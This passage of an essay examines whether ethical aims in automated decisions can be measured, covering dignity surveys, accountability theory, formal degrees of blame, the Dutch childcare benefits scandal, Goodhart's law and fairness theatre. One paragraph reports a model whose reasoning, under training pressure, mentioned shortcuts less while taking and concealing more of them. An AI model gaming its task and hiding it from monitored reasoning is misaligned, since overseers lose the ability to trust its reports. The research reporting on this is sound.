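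A third survey, of 800 Americans, found that claimants cared about accuracy almost as much as other people did, but gave speed only about half as much weight, even though claimants are the ones who have to wait. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise.

### Can a survey measure dignity?

In *Medical AI and human dignity* (2022), Formosa, Rogers and colleagues asked 478 North Americans to imagine being patients in two or three short scenarios. In each scenario, a health professional or an AI app either diagnosed a condition or decided who would receive a kidney or a ventilator. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far the decision-maker had treated them with dignity and respect. They also rated how dehumanising the experience was, for example whether they felt treated as an object.

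| Decision | Respect: human | Respect: AI | Dehumanisation: human | Dehumanisation: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition diagnosed | 3.69 | 3.39 | 2.50 | 3.17 |
| No condition diagnosed | 3.55 | 3.14 | 2.78 | 3.26 |
| Kidney or ventilator given | 3.55 | 3.37 | 2.62 | 3.31 |
| Kidney or ventilator withheld | 3.06 | 2.80 | 3.01 | 3.52 |

Participants found the AI more dehumanising in all four cases. They also found it less respectful, but that difference was statistically significant only for diagnosis. The same researchers had earlier studied personnel decisions, including recruitment and dismissal, and found that perceptions of dignified treatment depended on both the decision-maker and the outcome.

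People could feel disrespected even when a human made the decision. After a health professional refused them a kidney or ventilator, one participant complained of being "treated as a number in an equation". This fits the university experiment, in which people also disliked human teams that relied on quantities.

### When people prefer the machine

In a field experiment, most job applicants who could choose between a human and an AI interviewer chose the AI. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, and let a further group choose. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, and a human recruiter always made the hiring decision, according to ERE's *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study* (2025). Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer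 than those interviewed by a human. Applicants rated the quality of the interview and the recruiter similarly whether the interviewer was a human or an AI, according to the study's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025).

eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants who were given a choice chose the AI interviewer, although applicants found it less natural and about 7% of its interviews had technical problems. They may have chosen it because they could book an AI interview sooner. Jabarian suggests another reason in Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*: many applicants, especially women, said they felt less judged by the AI. Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren made a similar point about people who are ashamed to confide in a human therapist.

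These applicants accepted an AI that asked questions, which is different from accepting one that decides who gets the job. Their choice is therefore compatible with the American job seekers' preference for having a human decide.

People may also prefer an algorithm to a manager they know. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study in which employees considered AI evaluations of their performance fairer and more accurate than the average manager's. People can also prefer human decisions without thinking they are fair. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), participants on average considered decision-making in both hiring and bail unfair.

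Whether people object also depends on the task. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment in which people considered algorithms and humans about equally fair at mechanical tasks such as work scheduling. It also notes that research on perceptions of algorithmic fairness comes almost entirely from Western democracies, so the Philippine experiment is a useful addition.

### Do these findings apply to language models?

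Many of the earlier participants probably imagined software that combined a few scores. Language models can take in people's own explanations, so the belief that software must ignore context is now less accurate than it was in 2020. The voice agent in the Philippines let applicants answer in their own words, and it seems to have used a language model, judging by the preregistration, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025).

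Two findings cast doubt on whether this will remove the objection. The students who read about performance reviews knew that the algorithm would assess the employee's own account of her year, but they still thought it would ignore context. In 2026, when many people had used chatbots for years, Wang and colleagues still found a strong preference for a human decision. However, they described the system only as "AI", so respondents may have imagined very different systems. None of these experiments had a language model make the decision. *For Me or Against Me?* suggests that people may revise their views of fairness as AI becomes more like a human.

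### What can a rating show?

The ratings partly measure how people feel about the outcome, so a low rating does not prove that someone was disrespectful. In the medical scenarios, people who received a kidney or ventilator from a health professional rated their treatment 0.49 points more respectful than people who did not, although the procedure was the same. This gap is larger than the difference between the human and the AI in any row of the table.

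Acceptance also does not prove that a process is respectful. An applicant who urgently needs work may choose an AI interviewer because it is available tonight. Another may give a friendly voice agent top marks without knowing that the company never listens to the recordings. She might change her rating if she found out, but the company's treatment of her would be the same either way.

The ratings still measure at least one part of dignity, which is whether people feel respected. Answers to the four questions about respectful treatment were fairly consistent with one another (reliability 0.85, where 1 is perfect). A hospital could use such questions to find out whether patients feel less respected after it introduces an app, or whether one group feels less respected than another.

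Some participants thought the questions did not apply. One wrote that an app can't really treat anyone with or without dignity and respect. The scale runs from "to a small extent" to "to a large extent", so it does not allow this answer. A patient who feels insulted by an app and a patient who thinks software can neither respect nor insult anyone might both choose 1.

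## Can accountability be calculated?

In a survey by Wang and colleagues, job seekers valued a right of appeal about as much when a hiring system made few mistakes as when it made many. This may be because an appeal obliges someone at the company to answer the applicant, even if the answer is still no. Having to answer is part of accountability, a word related to counting. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) retells the theory that the idea goes back to 1085, when William I made the property holders of England give him a count of what they owned. The relationship has since almost reversed, and citizens now expect the authorities to account to them.

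### What does accountability consist of?

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A minister who volunteers a statement and takes no questions is therefore not being accountable. The consequences can be informal. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but can still be very effective in obtaining redress.

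People often confuse accountability with several other things. Suppose a programmer's mistake causes a benefits office to stop a mother's payments.

| Idea | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Whose acts made a difference? | The programmer's, and those of a manager who skipped a test |
| Blame | Who should have acted differently? | The manager, who knew the test mattered |
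| Liability | Who has to pay? | The office's insurer |
| Transparency | What can outsiders see? | The code, if the office publishes it |
| Accountability | Who must justify the decision, to whom, and what could follow? | The director, to a court that can restore the payments |

Compensation alone is not enough for accountability, because an insurer can pay the mother without anyone explaining what happened. Publishing the code is not enough either, since no particular forum has to examine it. Bovens also separates accountability from consultation, which takes place before a decision. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council about Smart Check, but the council could only advise. Even a judge who bears the moral weight of a sentence, as Susienka wants, may not have to answer to anyone for it.

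A company that promises to be accountable may mean only that it intends to behave responsibly. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this accountability as a virtue and contrasts it with accountability as a mechanism, the relationship between actor and forum. The virtue is hard to measure because people disagree about what responsible behaviour is, whereas it is much easier to check whether the relationship exists.

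### Degrees of responsibility

The most careful attempts to calculate anything close to accountability come from computer scientists who study causation. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that person's act becomes decisive. Someone whose act was not a cause of the outcome has a degree of 0.

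If eleven people vote and the winner gets six votes, each of those six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1, because the result would have changed if any one of them had voted the other way. If the winner gets all eleven votes, six people would have to switch to change the result, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6.

An engineer can use degrees of responsibility to decide where to add a backup. If one component has a degree of 1 for keeping the system running, its failure alone will stop the system. If three components each have a degree of 1/3, the system can survive the failure of any two.

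The degrees of responsibility add up to 6 for the six voters in the close election and to 11/6 for the eleven in the unanimous one, so they are not shares of a whole. The degrees also depend on which changes the modeller allows. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers two voters on the same side, one with 8 votes and the other with 3. The smaller voter has a degree of 1/2, because those 3 votes would be decisive if the larger voter split 4–4. If the larger voter had to cast all 8 votes together, the smaller one could never be decisive and would have a degree of 0.

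### Degrees of blame

Responsibility in this sense does not depend on what people knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility someone should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

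A doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if we calculate it from what he knew, but high if we calculate it from what he should have known. Chockler and Halpern remark that a lawyer would have to persuade the court which of these to use. The formula cannot settle that question, which is often what the trial is about.

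Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, which matter for moral judgement. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) add both. To find how blameworthy an act is for a bad outcome, they compare it with each alternative and calculate

δ × (N − extra cost)/N

Here δ is how much less likely the outcome would have been under the alternative, and the extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost the person. The degree of blameworthiness is the highest result across all alternatives.

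Suppose an official stops a family's benefits when there is a 30% chance that the family has done nothing wrong. An hour-long phone call beforehand would have reduced the chance of wrongly stopping the payments to 10%, so the difference, δ, is 0.2. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reduce her blameworthiness to allow for the effort of the call, and N determines by how much. If N is 5 hours, her degree of blameworthiness is 0.2 × 4/5, or 0.16. If N is 2 hours, it is 0.1. They admit that the size of this reduction is "somewhat subjective".

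Accountability is harder to calculate for groups. Suppose an office will drop a harsh rule if at least three of its five directors object, and all five stay silent. Each director's degree of responsibility for the rule's survival is 1/3, because two others would have to object before that director's objection could be decisive. But if each was rightly certain that the others would stay silent, each one's degree of blameworthiness is 0, because objecting alone would have changed nothing. If the five are treated as a single agent, their degree of blameworthiness is 1, because together they could have ended the rule. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find a similar problem among fishermen who together exhaust a fishery, and leave open how to divide a group's blame among its members.

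We cannot tell from any of these numbers who has to answer for the rule. Each director's degree of responsibility would be 1/3 whether parliament could question and dismiss them or nobody outside the office knew their names. A modeller could add a variable for parliament's power to dismiss the directors, but somebody would first have to give parliament that power. People can also be accountable for things they did not cause. For example, a minister who took office last week may have to explain to parliament what her department did last year.

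### Many hands and responsibility gaps

It is often hard to tell who contributed to what an organisation did. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. Bovens describes how decisions pass through committees and across desks, and how people often leave before anyone can see that their ideas worked badly. An organisation's actions are then often the product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computing makes the problem worse. With AI, one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it to a public body, whose staff choose the threshold and act on the scores.

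Machines that learn add another difficulty, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in 2004. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises the argument, a manufacturer does not fully control what a learning machine does, so it is hard to hold the manufacturer responsible. Society must then either ban the machine or accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for what it does.

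Later philosophers divided this gap into four. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) lists them as gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The division matters because one gap can exist without another. If software makes a wrong diagnosis, a hospital might find nobody at fault and still know who must explain the error to the patient and the regulator, which would be a gap in culpability but not in public accountability.

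When an automated system fails, people sometimes blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Narayanan describes a pattern that could produce this result. Vendors promise that their software is fully automated, but when it makes mistakes, they point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision.

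### Assigning responsibility in advance

Organisations can decide who will answer for a failure before it happens. Bovens describes four ways to deal with the problem of many hands. A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, its most senior official, any member, or each person in proportion to what they did. A degree of responsibility might help with the last, which Bovens considers the fairest to individuals. Courts often choose the organisation because they then do not need to find out which official did what.

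A good reply to Matthias is that ministers already answer for officials whose actions they could not have predicted, and a company that uses a learning machine can answer for it in the same way. But the person who answers also needs enough information to explain the system and enough authority to change it. If a hospital names a junior nurse as the "responsible human" for its diagnostic software, it has chosen in advance whom to blame, but the nurse cannot explain or change the software.

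AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make it more important to settle early who is responsible for their actions. An employee who approves a payment is responsible for it by default. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that when an agent approves one, nobody is responsible unless the surrounding system assigns responsibility to someone. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that people often treat an agent's owner as responsible, but asks whether it should be the user who prompted the action or the organisation that deployed the agent.

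Agents can also pass tasks to other agents, and nobody can reasonably expect a user to check the whole chain. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. Since an agent has no money of its own, a company would have to cover that liability. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a way to identify from agents' records which of them caused a harm. This would give a forum better evidence but would not replace the forum.

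Even when responsibility is clearly assigned, accountability may not do everything for AI systems that it does among people. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) observes that a scientist is careful partly because she knows a mistake could affect her future. If an AI system makes the same mistake, the consequences fall outside the process that chose the action, though a fine might still lead the company to restrict its agents.

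Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that the problem goes deeper than poor organisation. They treat responsibility as shares that must add up to 1. Only those who helped to cause an outcome can have a share, at least one share must be more than trivial, and nobody's share may exceed the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome. Suppose n people and AI agents influence one another in a loop, and A measures, from 0 to 1, how independently of humans the least autonomous agent acts and forms beliefs. In their model, nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − A. The shares then add up to at most

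n × (1 − A)

which is less than 1 whenever A is greater than 1 − 1/n. For a doctor and two agents, the limit is 2/3. If A is 0.8, the shares add up to at most 0.6, and 40% of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

The proof depends heavily on the limit set by foresight, and that limit is hard to accept. Suppose a man drops a brick from a bridge with a 10% chance of hitting someone, and it does. His share of the responsibility could be at most 10%, and nobody would bear the rest, although he acted alone and no AI was involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that courts can also hold several defendants collectively liable for a harm that cannot be divided, and they think highly autonomous systems will need similar arrangements. Their theorem is a better argument against treating accountability as a set of shares than against the possibility of holding anyone accountable for what AI agents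 do.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005, the Dutch tax authority has paid part of parents' childcare costs and reclaimed the money from those it considered not entitled. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), a report by a committee of the lower house of parliament, examines how this went wrong. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, had recommended a clause that would let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The government refused. It argued that the benefits department had so many payments to make that it had to work like a machine.

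Under what became known as the all-or-nothing approach, parents could lose their whole entitlement for a long period because of a fault in the paperwork. Officials also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from repaying in instalments. In a 2021 debate, *Verslag parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag*, a member of parliament cited a report that officials had applied this label to clear backlogs.

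By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress and the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the finance ministry's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). That is more than the nearly 35,000 parents whom the authorities wrongly accused of fraud, partly because the scheme also covers parents harmed by the harsh rules. Each recognised parent is entitled to at least €30,000. The average is about €40,400, and the total had passed €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to government answers to the upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2026).

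Accountability failed for years in every part of Bovens's definition. The committee found that the tax authority gave out very little information and officials sometimes supplied documents for court cases late, incomplete or not at all. Parliament repeatedly received late, incomplete or wrong answers to its questions. Administrative courts upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, although the law did not require it. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families in 2017, but the government saw this as an isolated case.

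Responsibility was also spread across ministries. The finance ministry ran the scheme, while the social affairs ministry set the policy. Social affairs officials warned in August 2013 that reclaiming everything was a heavy punishment for parents who had not known they were doing anything wrong. When presenting the findings (*Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, 2020), the committee's chair said that somebody else had always had to take the first step or the final one. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, more than seven years after the officials' warning.

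An accuracy figure calculated from the tax authority's own records would not have revealed this. Suppose software flags only files that contain a fault. One mother received €12,000 and cannot document €300 of her costs, so the tax authority reclaims all of it. In the confusion matrix she is a true positive. The records may also be wrong. In a 2024 debate, *Rapport van de parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening*, a member of parliament said that the tax authority had placed an excessive burden of proof on parents while losing documents they had sent. A parent whose documents were lost would also appear as a true positive.

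An independent check of a random sample could have found many of these mistakes, but the checkers would have had to listen to the parents. The redress scheme shows how much difference listening can make. About 14,740 parents, a third of all those recognised, failed to qualify after a quick first check and succeeded only after a full assessment, which allowed more time and room for them to tell their story.

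Narayanan counts the scandal among many cases in which the root cause of harm was a lack of explanation and appeal. He says such systems give people no opportunity to appeal, which is slightly too strong here, because Dutch parents could go to court, though for years the courts did not protect them. The scandal is also only partly evidence about algorithms. The tax authority used nationality to select files for checks, but the committee's remit did not include risk profiles, and most of the failures the committee describes were by people who applied and defended a harsh rule.

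### What can an organisation measure?

An organisation can still measure many of the conditions that make accountability possible. These measures are useful, but each can look good even when nobody is accountable.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal rate | How many people dispute decisions | Few people appeal because the letters do not explain how |
| Reversal rate | How often a reviewer finds a mistake | Reviewers apply the same bad rule and reverse almost nothing |
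| Time to a reply | How long people wait | An automatic message arrives within a minute and answers no questions |
| Completeness of records | Whether anyone could reconstruct a decision | The records are perfect, but nobody has the right to demand them |

The reversal rate would have been particularly misleading in the Netherlands. The committee notes that one explanation for the long delay was that courts had upheld the practice. While judges accepted the all-or-nothing approach, a low reversal rate would have looked like evidence that officials were deciding correctly.

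The redress scheme's figures depend heavily on what the organisation counts. Of the decisions on objections from parents and other applicants, 37% upheld the objection wholly or partly. But nearly half of the completed objections ended without a decision, for example because the two sides reached a settlement. The true success rate could be anywhere from about a fifth to about two-thirds, depending on how many of those ended in the applicant's favour. The average time an advisory committee took fell from 28 weeks in 2024 to 21 weeks in late 2025, but this counts only from when a file was complete, so a year spent waiting for the file would not be included. At the end of 2025, about 8,700 of the 19,903 objections were still open.

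The share of parents who objected to their full assessment also fell, from 24% to 17%, before rising slightly to 18%. Caseworkers may have explained decisions better, or parents may have been tired of fighting. The rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but interviews with parents who did not object could.

An auditor could instead score an organisation on each of Bovens's conditions, but adding up the points would be a mistake. A company that explains every decision, answers every question and accepts criticism, but can never face consequences, might score six out of seven and still not be accountable by Bovens's definition.

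The conditions also have to apply to the same decision. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined documentation and other material about AI agents, and found 30 items in which effects on third parties were clearly visible. The people affected rarely received notice or had a way to challenge what the agent had done. A system that lets its user stop an agent and provides a complaints form would get full marks on a checklist of features, but a complaint may have no effect if the form cannot be linked to a particular action.

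A better test would be to choose 100 decisions at random and have an auditor check whether someone must explain each one, whether the person affected can reach them, and whether anyone could overturn the decision or impose a penalty. If only 40 decisions passed all three checks, the organisation would know that it had a serious problem and where to start. If all 100 passed, people could demand an explanation for every decision, but somebody would still have to judge whether each explanation was good enough.

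## What happens in an organisation when a number stands for an ethical aim?

An organisation that can properly account for only 40 of 100 decisions may set a target of 80 for next year. Managers will check progress against the target, and employees will know this. A target can be a good way to get things done, but it may leave out something else that matters, or people may find a way to reach it without making anyone more accountable.

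### Why the most profitable option is often unethical

Companies use AI to choose among very large numbers of options, such as the prices an insurer could offer each customer. Some options are profitable because they take advantage of people, for instance by charging more to customers unlikely to shop around. Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019) argue in *An Unethical Optimization Principle* that a system that maximises financial return is disproportionately likely to choose an unethical option, even if few such options exist, unless its objective takes sufficient account of this risk.

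Suppose a company has 90 ethical pricing strategies, with returns spread evenly between 0 and 100, and 10 unethical ones, with returns spread evenly between 0 and 110. The average return is 50 for the ethical strategies and 55 for the unethical ones. If the company picked a strategy at random, it would pick an unethical one 10% of the time, but its software picks the strategy with the highest return.

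Each unethical strategy has a 100/110 chance of returning no more than 100. The chance that this is true of all ten is (100/110)¹⁰, or about 38.6%. In the other 61.4% of cases, at least one unethical strategy returns more than any ethical strategy can. If none of them does, all 100 strategies are equally likely to be the best, so the best one is unethical in a tenth of these cases. The total is

0.614 + 0.386 × 0.1 = 0.653

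The software therefore chooses an unethical strategy about 65% of the time. With 900 ethical strategies and 100 unethical ones, it would do so more than 99.9% of the time, because it would have far more chances to find an unethical strategy that returns over 100.

Beale and colleagues measure this effect by comparing odds. If η is the share of strategies that are unethical and p is the chance that the chosen strategy is, the unethical odds ratio is

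Υ = p/(1 − p) ÷ η/(1 − η)

In the example, Υ is about 17. The effect depends on unethical strategies having some advantage. In the model, they look more profitable because the software does not account for the fines, compensation or boycotts that may follow. Their returns may be higher on average, more variable, or both.

The effect also depends on how common extreme returns are. If returns follow a bell curve, any such advantage makes an unethical choice almost certain once the number of strategies is large enough. If returns are fat-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, an ethical strategy can still have the highest return. Υ then levels off at (1 + γ)^ν as the number of strategies grows, where γ is how much more variable the unethical returns are and ν is lower for fatter tails. When ν is 7, Υ is about 1.4 if unethical returns vary 5% more than ethical ones, and about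 17 if they vary 50% more. If a tenth of the strategies are unethical, the chance of choosing one would be about 14% in the first case and 65% in the second.

These results assume that the strategies' returns are independent. If most of a company's 1,000 strategies are slight variations on the same ten ideas, it has far fewer real alternatives and the effect is weaker.

### Would a penalty solve the problem?

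If the company can identify the unethical strategies, deducting 10 from the return of each one would reduce the chance of choosing one from 65% to about 9%, and deleting them would reduce it to zero. Beale and colleagues recommend that systems with very many options explicitly reject unethical ones. The principle is therefore a reason to include ethical aims in a model rather than to avoid using models.

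Deleting only some of the unethical strategies helps less than one might expect. If the company deletes five of the ten, the software still chooses an unethical one about 41% of the time. If the company deletes nine, only one of the remaining 91 strategies is unethical, but the software chooses it about 10% of the time.

The same arithmetic can help an auditor who has time to examine only one strategy. Choosing the most profitable one would uncover an unethical strategy 65% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice. Beale and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators rank strategies by return and examine the most profitable first.

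The argument is limited by its definition of "unethical", which covers strategies that could lead people to penalise the company if they found out. The paper cites $276 billion in fines and other penalties for misconduct by Western banks. But on this definition, a company does nothing unethical if it humiliates people who will never be able to complain, and even a perfect forecast of future fines would not discourage it. The company could use a penalty larger than any fine it expects, but somebody would have to choose its size, as with the weights in any other objective.

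### When the measure becomes the target

Once an ethical aim is part of the objective, the number that represents it can cause new problems. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when policymakers use it to control something. The usual summary of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Suppose a benefits office makes 100 wrong decisions a month, and 40 of the people affected appeal and win. The number of successful appeals is then a fairly good sign of how many mistakes the office makes. If managers set a target of no more than 20 successful appeals, staff could meet it by halving the number of mistakes. They could also meet it with much less work by making the appeal form so long that only 20 people finish it.

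Measures of an organisation's ethical conduct can also hide serious failures. *SCOR* (2025), which proposes a framework for responsible innovation, imagines an organisation that says it adopted 90% of the recommendations from its design sessions with users. Interviews might reveal that it had quietly set aside the users' most important concerns. The percentage gives a larger font the same weight as a promise not to sell personal data. *SCOR* therefore recommends pairing such figures with interviews or surveys.

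Training can spoil a measure of an AI system's behaviour in the same way. A model's written reasoning can reveal that it took a shortcut instead of doing its task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, which describes a small, separate training run that put direct pressure on this reasoning. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. Counting only mentions would have suggested that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

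Staff who lengthen an appeal form presumably know that they are not making better decisions. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a different problem, "value capture", in which people start to care about a simplified version of their values, often a number, instead of the values themselves. Someone might buy a step counter to become healthier, then start to count any day with 10,000 steps as a good one, even if her knees hurt. A personnel manager who wanted to treat applicants fairly might feel she has succeeded once the gap in interview rates is below 5 percentage points. This is harder to correct than cheating, because she may not notice that anything is missing.

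Ricky Mouser, another philosopher, thinks something similar happens in AI research. In *Valuation Pipelines in AI*, a short essay on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, Mouser says that researchers spend little time choosing fairness metrics and instead look up the most popular papers and try to beat their results. Some metrics therefore succeed for reasons that have little to do with how well they represent fairness. Because everyone reports the same numbers, researchers can seem to agree about what fairness is when they have never discussed it. Mouser studies how researchers choose metrics, but the essay gives no data, so it is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

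### Can a customer correct a vendor's model?

Many organisations buy their AI systems and cannot change what those systems optimise. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested what these organisations can do about unfairness, using the records of 168,550 students at a public college in Ontario, Canada. The college uses early warning software to predict which new students are unlikely to complete their programmes, so that advisers can offer them help.

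The researchers could not experiment on the college's software, so they trained a similar model on its data and worked as if they could adjust the model's predictions but not inspect or retrain it. They applied six published methods for making predictions fairer and tested the results on 42,138 students whose records they had kept out of the training data.

One method, modification with bias scores, reverses selected predictions until a chosen disparity is small enough. Here, the rates at which the model wrongly flagged students who went on to succeed had to be within 5 percentage points of one another across genders. The method changed 4,842 predictions.

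| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, before correction | 12.2% | 23.0% | 10.8 points |
| Flagged, after | 3.7% | 8.6% | 4.9 points |
| Successful students wrongly flagged, before | 3.4% | 6.9% | 3.5 points |
| Successful students wrongly flagged, after | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3 points |
| Unsuccessful students missed, before | 56.1% | 40.6% | 15.5 points |
| Unsuccessful students missed, after | 83.7% | 73.4% | 10.3 points |

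All three gaps between women and men narrowed, largely because the corrected model flagged so few people. It missed 84 of every 100 women who went on to be unsuccessful, compared with 56 before, and nobody would have offered these students help. A manager who looked only at disparities would still conclude that the system had become fairer.

The method probably changed thousands of predictions to remove a disparity that affected a handful of students. Women and men were already within 5 points of each other, but the test data also included 42 students whose gender the college recorded as unknown. The published rates imply that 18 of these students succeeded and that the model had wrongly flagged 6 of those 18, or 33%, a far higher rate than for women or men.

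Two other methods widened one of the gaps. As the researchers implemented them, both treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. In the comparison by residency, that group was international students, although the model already predicted success for 91.6% of them and only 75.6% of domestic students. One of the methods changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the share of unsuccessful international students that the model missed rose from 56% to 77%.

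Part of the trouble is that these methods treat a prediction of success as a benefit. In lending it is a benefit, because it leads to a loan, but at this college a struggling student loses the offer of help if the model predicts that he will succeed. This is an example of Selbst and colleagues' portability trap.

The remaining methods had other drawbacks. One made the groups' flag rates nearly equal by flagging about half of all students. At that rate, each adviser at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. Another method, which fits a separate correction to each group, changed only 23 predictions when the researchers compared age groups and none when they compared students by gender or residency.

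McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for corrections that make the metrics on a dashboard converge while the mistakes that affect students stay the same or get worse. They mainly blame contracts that prevent a college from changing the data, the model or the definition of success, and do not think fairness theatre requires any intention to deceive. They recommend that colleges negotiate regular audits and the right to have models retrained, and give students authority over the choice of fairness criteria.

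The study is strong evidence that these corrections can backfire, but weaker evidence that the contract is the cause, because the researchers did not test what a college with full access to the model would have achieved. The assumption that the smallest group is the disadvantaged one came from the researchers' own implementations. When they instead treated the group with the lowest rate of predicted success as disadvantaged, one of the two methods narrowed the gap between domestic and international students from 16.1 points to 8.6, but it missed 50% of the unsuccessful domestic students instead of 44%. The other method made no changes.

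The researchers also found the problem by measuring. A dashboard listing how many unsuccessful students the model missed in each group, as well as the gaps between groups, would have shown that the first correction made things worse for both women and men. The college would still have had to question its definition of success, which counts a student who transfers to another institution as unsuccessful.

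### What do ethics staff say about metrics?

Someone in the organisation has to notice such problems and be able to act on them. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd call employees with this job "ethics owners". They argue that the work conflicts with three beliefs common in technology companies: that technology can solve social problems, that the most able people rise to the top, and that markets should decide what companies do. Ali, Christin and colleagues build on this analysis in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), which examines the practical obstacles. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies.

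These companies judged teams by "North Star" metrics, a few central figures such as revenue or monthly users. An intern whom the paper calls James worked at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by making it harder to use. He did not see anyone find convincing evidence of this while he was there. As with the software in Beale and colleagues' model, a harm counted for nothing at the company until somebody could attach a convincing figure to it.

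Other interviewees said their companies wanted them to define metrics for ethics itself. When one of them recommended software for comparing a model's performance across groups, engineers asked what score they needed, such as 80% or 85%. He often had no clear answer, because neither the law nor research had set a standard. The engineers' question was reasonable, since they needed to know when to stop, but they assumed somebody had already decided what would be fair.

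Some product teams also worried that making a model fairer would make it less accurate. Dave, who worked on user safety, often heard this worry but said it did not happen in practice. This is one person's experience, though it fits Elzayn and Goldin's proof that accuracy and fairness are not opposed in general.

Product managers controlled the time and money, while ethics staff could usually only make recommendations, and a better metric would not have changed that. A former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would support her team if it got in the way of a launch. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that staff relied on to persuade people; James, for example, had three bosses in three months.

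A director outside the ethics team gave a very different account. He said he had never needed to consult the fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and launch metrics, and ethical problems rarely came up. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised his company for racial bias in its algorithms. His metrics may have shown no problem because nobody had designed them to detect racial bias.

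Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations about similar work. Most said one of their biggest challenges was a lack of metrics that captured the work's true impact. This made it harder to show why the work mattered and to get credit or pay for it. Eleven of the 26 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and some volunteers struggled to fit it into their performance reviews. Other interviewees thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than missing ones.

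The interviewees in both studies had mostly kept their own view of what mattered and complained when the numbers did not reflect it. This suggests that they had not undergone value capture, though colleagues who never had reason to complain may have. The samples are also selective. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many declined, some because they had signed confidentiality agreements. Product managers might describe the same disputes differently.

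More recent research suggests that conditions have improved in some respects. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. Awareness of ethical problems has grown, addressing them has become more routine, and more companies use guidelines and software tools to do so. But staff often still lack training and support from their organisations, and the tools often do not fit the product they are working on. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States and only nine included anyone from Asia, so conditions may differ elsewhere.

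### Can metrics give ethics staff more power?

Many ethics staff would like their companies to measure more. Dave recalled being advised that if he could get the chief executive to make fairness or ethics a North Star metric, it "would have just changed everything". This hope is understandable, since employees' promotions often depended on these metrics, but Ali and colleagues do not describe a company that tried this.

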